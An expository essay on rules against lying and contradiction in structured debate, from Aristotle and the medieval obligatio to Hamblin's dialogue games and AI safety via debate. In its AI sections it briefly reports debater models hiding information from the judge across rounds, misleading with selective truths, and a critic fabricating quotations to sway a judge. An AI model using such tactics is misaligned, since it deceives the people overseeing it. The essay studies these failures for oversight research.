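# Rules against lying and inconsistency in structured adversarial dialogue

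## What the rules have to achieve

In a structured adversarial dialogue, two parties with opposed aims speak under fixed rules until a judge or a rule determines the winner. Examples include court trials, school debating contests, and the formal disputations that scholars held in ancient Greece, medieval Europe, India and Tibet. In 2018, researchers proposed supervising artificial intelligence through such a dialogue, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge.

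A structured adversarial dialogue has two sides, a way of deciding who won, and a limit on length. The sides may have chosen their positions or drawn them by lot. Usually a person decides who won. In the Greek contests, an audience may have judged the speakers, according to *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A rule can also decide the winner, such as a rule that whoever first contradicts himself loses. Without a limit on length, a losing side could talk forever. In *Topics*, his handbook for such contests, Aristotle complained of people who raise objections that would take longer to answer than the whole discussion lasts. He ranked this as the worst kind of objection, since it stops the argument and solves nothing. A medieval disputation ended when the opponent called "Cedat tempus" (time is up).

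The rules should help the side that is right to win. A simple ban on lying and inconsistency is hard to enforce, because the judge hears what the debaters say but cannot see what they believe.

### Lies, errors, misleading truths and contradictions

Suppose a court must decide whether a ferry sailed before or after a storm warning. In fact, the coastguard sent the warning at 9:20 and the ferry sailed at 9:40. Ben, for the passengers, argues that the ferry sailed after the warning, and Ana, for the ferry company, argues that it sailed before.

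Ben misreads his notes and opens by saying that the warning went out at 9:10. Ana answers that the ferry was at sea by 9:00, which she knows is false. She adds that the ferry's captain has obeyed every storm warning for twenty years. This is true, but she knows the captain was on leave that morning. She mentions his record so that the judge will think no warning had come yet. Ben then hands the judge the coastguard's log and reads out the time of the warning, 9:20.

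Ben's 9:10 is an honest error, a false statement that the speaker believed when he made it. Ana's 9:00 is a lie, a statement the speaker believes false and makes in order to have it believed. Her remark about the captain is a misleading truth, a true statement chosen to lead the listener to a false conclusion. Ben's two times form a contradiction, a set of one speaker's commitments that cannot all be true. A commitment is any statement that others can hold a speaker to in the dialogue, whether or not he believes it.

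The judge sees that only Ben has changed his story. His is also the only exposed falsehood, meaning a statement that the judge has seen to be false. It doesn't affect the answer, because the ferry sailed after the warning whichever time is correct. Under a strict lie penalty, where one exposed falsehood loses the whole debate, a judge who applies the rule correctly must still declare Ana the winner.

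The definition of a lie used here is close to the traditional one in philosophy. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives that definition four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement need not actually be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, thinking this untrue, and the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner has lied, on this definition, though checking could not have shown his statement to be false. Some philosophers count any statement made in order to deceive, true or not, as a lie. The narrower definition is more convenient for writing rules, because a misleading truth calls for a different remedy. A judge can check Ana's 9:00 against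 a harbour record, but her remark about the captain would pass any check of that kind.

A debater can also mislead with true statements for purposes other than changing the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, modelled a debater who must win and whose reports must be accurate enough to survive an opponent's challenge. The debater can still choose which correct claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. They showed that the debater can use these choices to pass the judge a little information about an unrelated matter in each round, and that the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while the verdict stays correct.

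### Truth-tracking and the two error rates

Rules are truth-tracking when the side with the correct answer usually wins under them. The natural measure is the probability that the verdict goes to the correct answer. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, applied the same standard to voting rules. They assumed that a right outcome exists independently of the procedure, and calculated how often each rule finds it. This standard is not needed if a procedure is valued only for its fairness. If each of 51 voters has a 60% chance of being right about a choice between two options, the majority is right 92.6% of the time. If each has a 51% chance, that drops to 55.7%. The accuracy of majority rule therefore depends on the voters. Likewise, a set of debate rules can be scored only for particular debaters, judges and questions.

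An average can also hide a type of question on which the rules always fail. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, therefore used "debate error", the distance between the winning answer and the true one, and mostly asked how large it can get in the worst case when both debaters play as well as possible. In the simplest version of their model, the world is a list of features, each argument reveals one feature, and nobody lies. They left out lies because a debater gains nothing by lying if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can test and punish it. The judge can still reach a wrong verdict. The correct answer is certain to win if each debater has at least as many turns as there are features that matter, since either debater can then reveal all of them. With fewer turns, it may lose. For example, if the question is whether an even number of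 ten switches are on, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off, a judge who has heard true reports about nine of them still has only a 50% chance of answering correctly.

So a perfect ban on lying would not be enough. Real bans are also imperfect, and any penalty for falsehood has two error rates. The honest-punishment rate is the share of honest debaters whom the judge punishes, where an honest debater is one who says only what he believes and may still make errors. The liar-escape rate is the share of liars whom she lets go:

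- honest-punishment rate = Pr(punished | said only what he believed)
- liar-escape rate = Pr(not punished | told at least one lie)

A judge who never punishes anyone has an honest-punishment rate of 0% and a liar-escape rate of 100%, and a judge who punishes everyone has the reverse, so neither rate means much without the other. The prevalence of lying also matters. If there are 1,000 honest debaters and 10 liars, a judge with an honest-punishment rate of 10% and a liar-escape rate of 40% punishes 100 honest debaters and 6 liars. The more a strict rule deters lying, the larger the share of punished debaters who are honest, unless the honest-punishment rate also falls.

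Rules with low error rates can also fail to track the truth, because a debater can sincerely defend the wrong answer or lie in support of the right one. A debater who misleads using only true statements counts as honest in both rates. If Ana had said nothing about 9:00 and relied on the captain's record, no penalty for falsehood could have applied to her.

### From Aristotle to debate between AI systems

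In the contests Aristotle described, a questioner puts propositions to an answerer who is defending a thesis, and tries to build an argument against the thesis from the answers. Aristotle held that the answerer should make any absurdity appear to come from the thesis and not from how he defended it. Medieval logicians tightened this format into the *obligatio*, a disputation in which the respondent takes on a duty to maintain a statement, often one known to be false. In 1970 the philosopher Charles Hamblin published formal dialogue games that track what each speaker is committed to. According to Uckelman's *Obligationes as Formal Dialogue Systems*, Hamblin cited the *obligatio* as an inspiration. *Topical Roots of Formal Dialectic* (2013) traces the line from Aristotle to present-day computational models of argument.

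We can learn a lot about consistency from this tradition, but less about truth. In the *obligatio*, the ordinary duty to grant what one believes had only a marginal role, and a respondent could start from a false statement and end with another without making a mistake.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, wanted a contest that the true answer wins. They cite neither Aristotle nor Hamblin. Their models were complexity theory and the programs that had learned Go by playing against themselves, so the likeness to older disputations is a resemblance and probably not a debt. The problem they started from is that developers often train AI systems by having people approve or reject what the systems produce, which stops working once people can no longer tell good answers from bad. Their remedy has five steps:

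1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and names the winner, following an instruction such as to choose whichever system said the most useful true thing.
5. Each system's training pushes it to win as often as it can, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

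Once training is over, users can stop after the second step and take the answer, since the debate is meant to shape what the system says at the start.

The method depends on a premise stated by Irving and his co-authors, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, they hope, the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. In their example, two systems, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the single line of attack and defence that two strong opponents thought most worth pursuing, not all the arguments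 for and against each place. One unanswered flaw is enough to lose the debate, however good the rest of the case is. Each system picks its own answer, so neither is assigned a falsehood to defend, as a lawyer or a competitive debater might be.

Irving and colleagues say that whether the premise is true is an empirical question, and that the answer may differ between settings. One point in its favour is that a lie tends to require more lies. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the company's shorter public account of the proposal, describes a game in which two people see a photograph, the judge does not, and one of them must pretend that a cat is a dog. The honest player says that a certain small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar has to call it a blade of grass, and then has to explain why there is no green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The honest player usually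 won, and the staff who tried the game usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar a chance. These were informal games among colleagues, so they are little more than an illustration.

In the experiment with handwritten digits, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Two programs that could see the whole digit took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time, even though the liar was credited with a win if any of the nine possible false digits would have fooled the judge. That is a large gain, but neither side could misreport a pixel. After its initial false claim, the liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which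 real pixels to reveal, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether debaters can refute invented facts.

Irving and colleagues themselves gave reasons to doubt the premise. They worried that people may believe whatever they want to hear. They also described a cycle that training could fall into, in which both systems become honest and forget how to point out lies because there are none to point out. Then one starts lying again and wins for a while. Later experiments with language models have had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews tests in which the debaters could read a passage and the judge could not. Debate can beat a single adviser in these tests, but its advantage weakens when the judge may read the passage too, which suggests that part of the benefit came from showing the judge relevant quotations. In *Debate Training Reduces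 Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a weakened judge of mathematical answers did better with a critic than without one, and better still when the first debater could reply to the critic. The same paper describes a critic that easily swayed the judge by routinely making up quotations or wrongly accusing its opponent of misreading the question, instead of criticising the mathematics.

How hard it is to lie depends partly on the rules. In the digit experiment, the honest side won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name his false digit before the first pixel. When the researchers dropped that requirement and counted any wrong guess by the judge as a win for the liar, the honest side's share fell to 74.4%. With four pixels, the same change lowered it from 85.2% to 59.7%.

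### What a rule-maker has to decide

Kovařík and Carey list what the designer of a debate controls: the question and the permitted answers, the language, the arguments allowed at each point, when the debate stops, which fact the judge checks, and how the debaters' rewards depend on the result. Rules against lying and inconsistency involve nearly all of these.

The rule-maker has to specify which answers a speaker may give, including whether "I don't know" is allowed. He also has to specify which statements become commitments and when a speaker may withdraw one; a right of retraction might have let Ben correct his 9:10 before it counted against him. He must decide what a contradiction proves about the speaker, and how to score a concession, a silence, or a false accusation of lying. He must also give debaters ways to expose falsehoods, chiefly by questioning the opponent and narrowing the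 dispute to a claim the judge can check for herself. It makes sense to set the penalty only after these rules are in place. He then has to decide whether the first exposed falsehood should lose the debate, and what allowance to make for honest mistakes. Finally, he has to test whether the finished rules lead to correct verdicts, using debates on questions to which somebody already knows the answer.

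## Fixing the permitted answers: Aristotle and the medieval obligatio

A rule-maker can prevent a good deal of evasion by limiting the replies a speaker may give. In Aristotle's contests, the questioner had to phrase each proposition so that the answerer could reply yes or no. The medieval *obligatio* added "I doubt it", and the rules of its main form left the respondent exactly one correct answer at every step. A respondent who follows these rules can always avoid contradicting himself, but an opponent can use them to lead him to accept almost any falsehood.

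### Aristotle's answerer

Aristotle distinguished between an answerer's fault in taking up a bad thesis and his fault in defending a thesis badly. Defending a thesis badly is the worse fault in these contests, according to Uckelman (2012), in *Interactive Logic in the Middle Ages*. To avoid taking up a bad thesis, Aristotle advised the answerer to try attacking it himself beforehand and to stay away from claims such as "nothing moves".

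Aristotle's advice to the answerer depends on the kind of conversation. A pupil should always state what he thinks, because nobody is trying to teach him something false. A competitor only needs to appear unaffected by the questioner. Aristotle found no existing rules for people who argue to examine a question together, so he supplied his own. In these discussions, the answerer should concede a premise only if people accept it more readily than the conclusion the questioner wants to reach, since a sound argument goes from the more familiar to the less familiar.

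The answerer should also ask whether the premise bears on the argument. If it is irrelevant, Aristotle let him concede it even if it is unpopular, though he should then say that it is unpopular, so as not to look like a simpleton. If it is relevant, he should say openly what it would do to his thesis. He may refuse a relevant premise that is too absurd to admit, while agreeing that the questioner's conclusion would follow from it. If he knowingly concedes a damaging premise, nobody can hold him "personally accountable" for what happens next.

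Under these rules, the answerer judges a premise by its reputation. He may refuse a true premise because hardly anyone believes it, and he should usually concede a false one that everyone believes. His answers also need not reflect his own beliefs. Someone defending Heraclitus's view that good and evil are the same will refuse to admit that contraries cannot belong to one thing at the same time. He may well believe this premise himself, but Aristotle explains that he has to speak as Heraclitus would. So even here, the judge learns from an answer what the speaker must defend, but little about what he believes.

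### How a positio works

The medieval authors used logic instead of reputation to fix the permitted answers. They described several kinds of *obligatio*, which differ in the duty the respondent takes on. In *depositio*, for instance, he must keep denying a certain statement, and in *dubitatio* he must keep doubting it. In *positio*, by far the most discussed kind, he must keep conceding a statement called the positum, which is normally known to be false.

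The opponent begins by putting forward a proposition, the positum. The respondent admits it if it could be true and refuses it if it is self-contradictory. Once he has admitted it, the opponent puts forward further propositions one at a time, and the respondent concedes, denies or doubts each one. Doubting a proposition means taking no position on it. Some authors allowed a fourth reply, pointing out that a proposition is ambiguous. The opponent tries to force the respondent into a contradiction. In *Obligationes*, Dutilh Novaes and Uckelman (2016) write that play stops when the opponent succeeds or when he calls time because the respondent has held out long enough. The players may then review the answers to see how well the respondent did.

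Walter Burley, a master of arts at Oxford, wrote the standard treatise around 1302. His rules for *positio*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in translation, come to this:

1. The respondent must concede the positum whenever the opponent puts it forward, in the same form, during the game.
2. He must concede whatever follows from the positum. He must also concede whatever follows from the positum together with propositions he has already conceded, or with the opposites of propositions he has correctly denied.
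3. He must deny whatever is incompatible with the positum, or with the positum together with those same earlier answers.
4. Any other proposition is irrelevant, and he must answer it according to "its own quality". He concedes it if he knows it to be true, denies it if he knows it to be false, and doubts it if he does not know.

The words "in the same form" in the first rule matter when one thing has two names. If the positum is "Marcus is Roman", the respondent need not concede "Tullius is Roman" until it is settled that Marcus is Tullius. Burley adds "known to be such" to the parts of the second and third rules that involve earlier answers, apparently so that the respondent does not have to base his answers on logical connections he cannot see.

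Suppose that two men called Plato and Socrates are both sitting in the lecture hall where the game takes place.

| The opponent puts forward | In fact | The respondent | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plato is running (the positum) | False | Admits it | It could be true |
| Plato is moving | False | Concedes | It follows from the positum |
| Plato is sitting | True | Denies | It is incompatible with the positum |
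| Socrates is sitting | True | Concedes | It is irrelevant and true |
| The pope is sitting | Unknown | Doubts | It is irrelevant and he does not know |
| Plato and Socrates are either both sitting or both not sitting | True | Denies | It is incompatible with his earlier answers |

The opponent now calls time, and the respondent has won. He has conceded one falsehood besides the positum and denied two truths, but his answers could all be true together in a situation where Plato runs while Socrates sits.

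The last proposition shows why Burley told players to watch the order. It is irrelevant to the positum alone, because nothing about Socrates follows from Plato's running. If the opponent had put it forward first, the respondent would have had to concede it as true. He would then have had to deny that Socrates is sitting, even though he could see Socrates sitting in front of him.

### Why a careful respondent is safe

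The main result about these rules, as Uckelman states it, is that the respondent's answers are always consistent with one another if the positum is possible. The short proof uses "open" situations, in which the positum and everything the respondent has conceded so far are true, and everything he has denied is false. He has contradicted himself exactly when no open situation is left.

At the start there is at least one open situation, because the positum is possible. Now suppose there is at least one before some later step. The next proposition falls under one of three cases:

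- If it follows from the positum and the earlier answers, it is true in every open situation, so conceding it rules none of them out.
- If it is incompatible with them, it is false in every open situation, so denying it rules none of them out.
- If it is irrelevant, it is true in some open situations and false in others. Conceding it keeps the first group, denying it keeps the second, and doubting it keeps both.

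So at least one open situation remains after every step. Uckelman's formal model of Burley's game uses the same idea. Each concession or denial removes the situations inconsistent with it, and the respondent loses if none remain.

In the third case, neither answer creates a contradiction. A respondent who answered every irrelevant proposition by coin toss would break the fourth rule but stay as consistent as one who answered truthfully. He could also avoid contradiction by doubting everything after the positum, but that breaks the rules as well. A respondent can therefore answer badly without contradicting himself.

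Even with rules that guarantee safety, the respondent could lose, because he had to work out without delay what followed from a growing list of answers. In *Medieval obligationes as logical games of consistency maintenance* (2005), Catarina Dutilh Novaes considered a strategy of imagining a single complete situation before the game and answering everything from it, but rejected it as impractical. The players can say too many things for anyone to settle them all in advance, and the respondent does not learn the positum until the game begins.

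The respondent can also make the mistake of admitting a positum that only looks possible. Medieval authors judged this more harshly than poor defence, the reverse of Aristotle's ranking. In one of Burley's puzzles the positum is "You are in Rome, or you must concede that you are in Rome". The respondent is not in Rome, and nothing yet obliges him to concede that he is, so he denies the second half when the opponent puts it forward by itself. But the positum and that denial together imply that he is in Rome, so he must now concede that he is, which he has already denied having to do. The proof above doesn't cover such cases because it assumes that a proposition keeps the same truth value throughout the game, and propositions about the respondent's own duties may not. Uckelman reports that Burley's solution is to refuse to admit the positum. In an earlier paper, Uckelman instead reports that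 Burley rejects a later step, where the respondent agrees that the conclusion follows.

The converse does not hold. Uckelman (2010) points out in *Dialogical Properties of Obligationes* that a respondent who survives has not shown that his positum is possible, because the opponent may not have reached the proposition that would have defeated him. Under Paul of Venice's rule, the respondent wins if the opponent gives up first, so a win may show only that the opponent ran out of ideas.

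### How to prove a falsehood

Burley knew that his rules could lead a truthful respondent far from the truth. Let *p* be a false positum and *q* any other falsehood that could be true together with *p*.

1. The opponent posits *p*. The respondent admits it, because it is possible.
2. The opponent puts forward "not-*p* or *q*". Unless this already follows from *p*, it is irrelevant. It is also true, because *p* is false. Either way the respondent must concede it.
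3. The opponent puts forward *q*. The respondent has conceded *p*, which rules out the first half of "not-*p* or *q*", so the second half follows and he must concede it.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the positum is "You are in Rome", and the respondent is neither in Rome nor a bishop. He concedes "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop", which is true because he isn't in Rome. Together with the positum, this commits him to conceding that he is a bishop. Burley's list of useful rules includes the general result that an opponent can use a false but possible positum to prove any falsehood compatible with it. He did not regard this as a defect, since the game was about how propositions are related, not about establishing facts.

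This dependence on the order of propositions is a serious defect for anyone who wants the right side to win. The opponent could equally have begun with "You are not a bishop". Because this is irrelevant and true, the respondent would concede it and would then have to deny that he is a bishop. The same positum, facts and rules can therefore lead one respondent to concede that he is a bishop and another to deny it, both consistently. A judge who looks only for contradictions cannot tell which is right.

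A respondent who makes no errors of fact or logic gives false answers only if the positum is false, because truths imply only truths and he answers irrelevant propositions truthfully. A debater who defends a wrong answer is in the position of a respondent with a false positum. Ana, for example, argued that the ferry sailed before the storm warning, when in fact it sailed after. Ben could put to her that either the ferry did not sail before the warning or someone forged the coastguard's log. This is true, because the ferry did not sail before the warning. If Ana concedes it and keeps to her case, she must say that someone forged the log. She has not contradicted herself, and under Burley's rules she has played well.

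Ben still gains something if the judge can examine the log and sees that it is genuine, because she then knows that Ana has conceded at least one false thing. Drawing out consequences can thus help expose a wrong answer, provided that reaching a plain falsehood counts against the speaker, which it doesn't in the *obligatio*.

An honest error can do the same damage as a false positum. If the respondent concedes an irrelevant proposition that he wrongly believes, the second rule obliges him to concede whatever follows from it and his other answers. Under Burley's rules, he cannot withdraw the original concession.

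### Swyneshed's rules and their price

Two later Oxford logicians objected that Burley's rules make the respondent's answers depend on earlier steps in the disputation. Read (2013), in *Obligations, Sophisms and Insolubles*, calls this the dynamic nature of the old rules. Richard Kilvington, writing around 1325, thought that an opponent should not be able to force any falsehood he liked on the respondent, or to change an answer by changing the order of the propositions. He wanted the respondent to concede what would be true if the positum were true. For example, if the positum is that the respondent is in Rome, a respondent who is not a bishop should still deny being one, because being in Rome would not make him a bishop.

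Roger Swyneshed, writing between 1330 and 1335, got rid of the forced falsehood by changing one definition. For him, a proposition is relevant only if the positum by itself implies it or rules it out. Earlier answers no longer count. His rules for *positio* are therefore:

1. Concede the positum.
2. Concede whatever follows from the positum alone.
3. Deny whatever is incompatible with the positum alone.
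4. Answer everything else according to its own quality, as in Burley's fourth rule.

In the Rome game, "You are a bishop" does not follow from "You are in Rome", so it is irrelevant whatever else the respondent has conceded. The respondent denies it because it is false. The three sets of rules compare as follows, with Kilvington's principle applied to the same game.

| Proposition | Burley | Kilvington | Swyneshed |
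|---|---|---|---|
| You are in Rome (the positum) | Concede | Concede | Concede |
| You are not in Rome or you are a bishop | Concede | Deny | Concede |
| You are a bishop | Concede | Deny | Deny |
| Could these answers all be true? | Yes | Yes | No |

Swyneshed's respondent says that he is in Rome, that he is either not in Rome or a bishop, and that he is not a bishop. Any two of these could be true together, but not all three. Swyneshed accepted this, writing that "three incompatible propositions must be granted, and four, and so on". He also accepted that a respondent may concede an "or" statement and deny both its halves. The respondent does so in this game if the opponent also puts forward "You are not in Rome", which he has to deny. Similarly, he may concede both halves of an "and" statement but deny the whole. He concedes that he is in Rome, because he must, and that he is not a bishop,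 because it is true. Yet he denies "You are in Rome and you are not a bishop", because the positum does not settle it and it is false.

Under Swyneshed's rules, these clashes arise only when someone combines the answers to relevant propositions with the answers to irrelevant ones. The answers to relevant propositions are consistent with one another, since they would all be true if the positum were. The answers to irrelevant ones are also consistent with one another, since they all describe the world as the respondent knows it. No proposition ever gets two opposite answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that keeping the two groups apart would remove the contradictions, but that Swyneshed accepted them without discussing such a separation.

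Swyneshed's rules preserve truth better, because the false positum affects only what follows from it or conflicts with it, and the respondent answers everything else according to what he knows. They work less well if a judge treats any contradiction as grounds for defeat, because she would then punish a respondent who had followed them perfectly. Kilvington's principle keeps the answers consistent without letting the falsehood affect unrelated ones, but it requires the respondent to know what would have been the case if the positum were true. Two debaters could argue indefinitely about whether he would have gone to Rome as a pilgrim or on business, for example, because logic can't settle the question.

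Uckelman makes a different objection to Swyneshed's version, that it is no longer a disputation. Earlier answers never affect later ones, so a repeated proposition always gets the same answer, and the opponent could write out all his propositions, hand over the list and leave. Under Burley's rules, earlier answers can affect later ones, so the opponent can gain by repeating a proposition. For example, a respondent who at first doubted that the pope is in Rome may later have to concede it.

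Richard Lavenham and John of Wesel adopted Swyneshed's approach, but by the end of the fourteenth century most authors had returned to Burley's. Ralph Strode, among others, argued against Swyneshed, and Dutilh Novaes (2006), in *Formalizations après la lettre*, describes Strode's treatise as the return of consistency maintenance. Kilvington's principle, which an anonymous Oxford treatise developed into a full set of rules, had almost no followers.

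### What the practice was for

Historians still disagree about the purpose of obligational disputations. No record of one survives, so they rely on the treatises. *Obligations and Disputations* (Read 2009) lists seven explanations that scholars have offered and favours the plainest, that the disputations were exercises for students. Several medieval authors describe them that way. The fullest statement is in the anonymous treatise that developed Kilvington's principle. It says the art trains the respondent to keep track of what he has conceded and denied, because an opponent may put forward many things in the hope that the respondent will forget some. The treatise then compares the good respondent to a liar, for whom "it is important … to have a good memory".

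That leaves open what the exercise was meant to practise. Paul Spade and Norman Kretzmann took it to be counterfactual reasoning, working out what would be true if something false were true. Kilvington's remarks support this reading, but Burley's rules do not, since going to Rome would not make anyone a bishop, and what would be true there does not depend on the order of the questions. Mikko Yrjönsuuri proposed that *obligationes* give a theory of thought experiments. Uckelman objects that one person can reason in either way alone, so neither reading explains why the game needs two players. The objection is weaker if the purpose was training, because an examiner can help a student practise reasoning he could do alone.

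Eleonore Stump saw the game as a tool for solving sophisms and paradoxes, while Henrik Lagerlund and Erik Olsson saw it as a theory of belief revision, or how to adjust one's beliefs after accepting something that conflicts with them.

Chris Martin and Dutilh Novaes read the *obligatio* as a game of consistency maintenance. In Dutilh Novaes's 2005 version, the respondent loses if he concedes a contradictory set of propositions, and the opponent loses if the respondent stays consistent for the agreed time. This reading fits Burley very well because it explains why the two players have opposed aims, why logical relations override the truth, and why a game can be hard even though a safe answer always exists. It does not fit Swyneshed, whose respondent may have to give answers that cannot all be true. Dutilh Novaes (2006) tested the game idea on Swyneshed's treatise and took the respondent's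 task there to be inference recognition, which means seeing whether the positum implies or excludes each proposition. If that is right, Burley and Swyneshed set different tests under the same name, and the search for a single purpose may be a mistake.

By 2011 Dutilh Novaes thought that the comparison with games had left out the obligation itself, since it did not explain what it means to be obliged to a statement. She now read the treatises more broadly, as a theory of how people manage their commitments in a rational discussion. She drew on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who explains meaning through what speakers commit themselves to. A respondent who concedes that he is in Rome commits himself to that statement and its consequences without coming to believe it. The new reading also gives "I doubt it" a clearer role, as the answer of someone who takes on no commitment either way. Hamblin's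 dialogue games also use this notion of commitment.

Peter King makes a similar suggestion. Although no disputations survive, medieval philosophers often used obligational moves in arguments about other things, and King concluded that the rules were a method for conducting arguments on any subject. The wording of academic texts gives both readings some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medieval scholars used the phrase "has to be granted" well outside treatises on *obligationes*, normally for things they took to be true.

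## Recording commitments and allowing withdrawals

Under Burley's rules, a respondent who concedes something by mistake has to keep to it until the opponent calls time. Letting him take it back seems fairer, but if speakers can take back anything at any time, nobody can build an argument on what they have said. Since 1970, logicians have designed dialogue games that keep a list of each speaker's commitments and set conditions for removing a statement from it.

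### What the list contains

Hamblin, whose *Fallacies* (1970) started this line of work, called the list a commitment store. Walton (2011), in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*, quotes Hamblin's definition. A speaker is committed to a statement if he makes it, if he agrees to it when someone else makes it, or if it clearly follows from other statements he has made or agreed to.

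The store records statements, not beliefs, because the opponent and the judge can only hear statements. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, gives the example of an accused man who knows he is guilty but defends his innocence. A list of beliefs and their consequences would also be too long. Woods and Walton (1978), in *Arresting Circles in Formal Dialogues*, considered counting everything that follows from a speaker's beliefs as a commitment, but did not use this for Hamblin's game, because stores there are finite and even one belief would create infinitely many commitments.

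Some later games do have rules about belief. Computer scientists in Toulouse and Liverpool designed such games for software. A "careful" speaker, for example, may assert something only if he can use his own beliefs and the other side's commitments to construct an argument for it, but not a stronger one against it. These rules let researchers prove a good deal about how the dialogues turn out. But they lack what Prakken calls a public semantics, because whether a move is legal depends on the speaker's private beliefs, so a human judge could not enforce them.

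The medieval *obligatio* fits the same scheme, except that only one player has commitments. In Uckelman's formal version, the opponent's store stays empty because he puts propositions forward without vouching for them. The respondent adds his answer to his store at each turn and never removes anything. Uckelman represents the players' knowledge separately, using a logic of knowledge, because the respondent needs his knowledge to answer irrelevant propositions.

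One published list of thirteen desirable features for such games includes the right to withdraw commitments, arguing that there would be no point in talking without it. Uckelman's counterexample is the *obligatio*, a dialogue worth having even though nobody can withdraw anything. This is a fair objection if the aim is to test whether someone can stay consistent, but less convincing if the aim is to find the right answer, because a mistaken concession that can't be withdrawn can affect every later answer.

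### Hamblin's game

Hamblin called his main example the Why-Because system with questions. Two players, White and Black, take turns choosing from five types of move, and each can see both commitment stores.

| Move | Use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Statement A | To assert A | A enters the speaker's store |
| No commitment A | To withdraw A, or to make clear that one never held it | A leaves the speaker's store if it was there |
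| Question A, B, … | To ask whether the hearer thinks these statements true | The hearer takes a position or declines to |
| Why A? | To ask for a reason to accept A | The hearer asserts A, gives up A, or states some B together with "if B then A" |
| Resolve A | To point out that the hearer is committed to both A and not-A | The hearer must withdraw one of them |

Suppose White says that the ferry sailed after the warning and Black asks why. White may answer that the harbour log records a 9:40 departure, and that if it does, the ferry sailed after the warning. Both statements enter White's store, and Black can now ask for reasons for either. White may also just repeat his claim. As Walton observes, the rule therefore differs from an ordinary burden of proof, under which a speaker must support a challenged claim. Hamblin considered requiring that both players already accept every reason, but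 thought this unnecessarily strong.

The last move in the table is useful only if the rules allow a store to become inconsistent. Hamblin wanted to model conversations like those of Socrates, in which a questioner leads someone to contradict himself, so he had to allow contradictions in the store.

Krabbe (1990), in *Inconsistent Commitments and Commitment to Inconsistencies*, adds that no rule could exclude every inconsistency. A rule-maker can forbid a speaker to state both A and not-A, and can also forbid some less obvious contradictions. But once a language can express claims about "all" and "some" as freely as modern logic does, no mechanical test can determine in every case whether a set of statements is consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege didn't notice that his published system for the foundations of arithmetic was inconsistent until Bertrand Russell pointed it out.

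Krabbe distinguishes a fallacy, which breaks the rules of the dialogue, from a blunder, which the rules permit but is bad play, like a poor move in chess. He would treat only the most explicit contradictions as fallacies, and he doubts that the rules need to forbid even those. In one of his examples, Sue accuses Bill of leaving a greasy spot on her book. Bill answers that he never borrowed it, that the spot was already there, and that he returned it spotless. This is a weak defence, but any one of the three statements might be true, and one true statement would clear him.

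A careful speaker can also contradict himself on purpose. An author may believe every statement in his book and still write in the preface that at least one of them must be wrong, because people make mistakes. His statements, including the one in the preface, cannot all be true, though each is reasonable. A debater who likewise admits that he has probably made a mistake somewhere would lose under a rule that punished every contradiction.

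### The demand to resolve a contradiction

Mackenzie (1979), in *Question-begging in non-cumulative systems*, gave the demand for resolution a wider use. Prakken describes two situations in which a player may make it:

- The other player's commitments are immediately inconsistent. He must then withdraw one of the statements responsible.
- The other player has challenged a statement that follows immediately from his own commitments. He must then accept the statement or withdraw one of the commitments that imply it.

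The word "immediately" limits the demand to evident cases. From A, "if A then B" and "if B then C", B follows immediately but C does not. To expose a contradiction several steps away, the opponent first has to get the speaker to accept the steps in between. This protects a speaker who missed a remote consequence of what he said, but it also gives an evasive speaker more chances to back out.

In the original ferry debate, Mackenzie's rule would let Ana demand that Ben resolve the contradiction between his two times for the warning. He would withdraw 9:10 and carry on without losing the debate. But the demand doesn't determine which statement he must withdraw. Ben could equally have withdrawn 9:20, which was correct, and a dishonest speaker will keep whichever statement helps him more.

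The demand also presupposes that both sides accept the same logic. *Dialethic Dialogue*, a 1998 conference paper, examines a descendant of Mackenzie's game in which players may never withdraw a basic logical principle. It concludes that philosophers who think some contradictions are true could not argue their case in this game, because the rules already assume that they are wrong.

In other respects Mackenzie's game is only weakly adversarial. A claim enters both players' commitment stores, on the principle that silence implies consent, and stays in the hearer's until the hearer challenges it. The game has no rule for when a dialogue ends or who has won, and players may exchange unrelated claims.

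### The problem of retraction

In *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (1999), Krabbe imagines a speaker who admits that a certain man is trustworthy. When the opponent concludes that the speaker must accept the man's statement, the speaker says that perhaps the man is not really trustworthy. Hamblin's game allows both players to go on like this forever. The problem is that the opponent was relying on the admission, and an accurate record does not solve it because nobody disputes what the speaker said.

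But a dialogue that allows no withdrawals makes little sense either. If one speaker persuades the other, the persuaded speaker has to give up a claim or a doubt. It would be unreasonable to keep every claim regardless of the arguments against it, and nobody can repair a contradiction without withdrawing something. The problem of retraction is to write rules that permit withdrawals when they are necessary or harmless, and prevent or penalise them when they would wreck the discussion.

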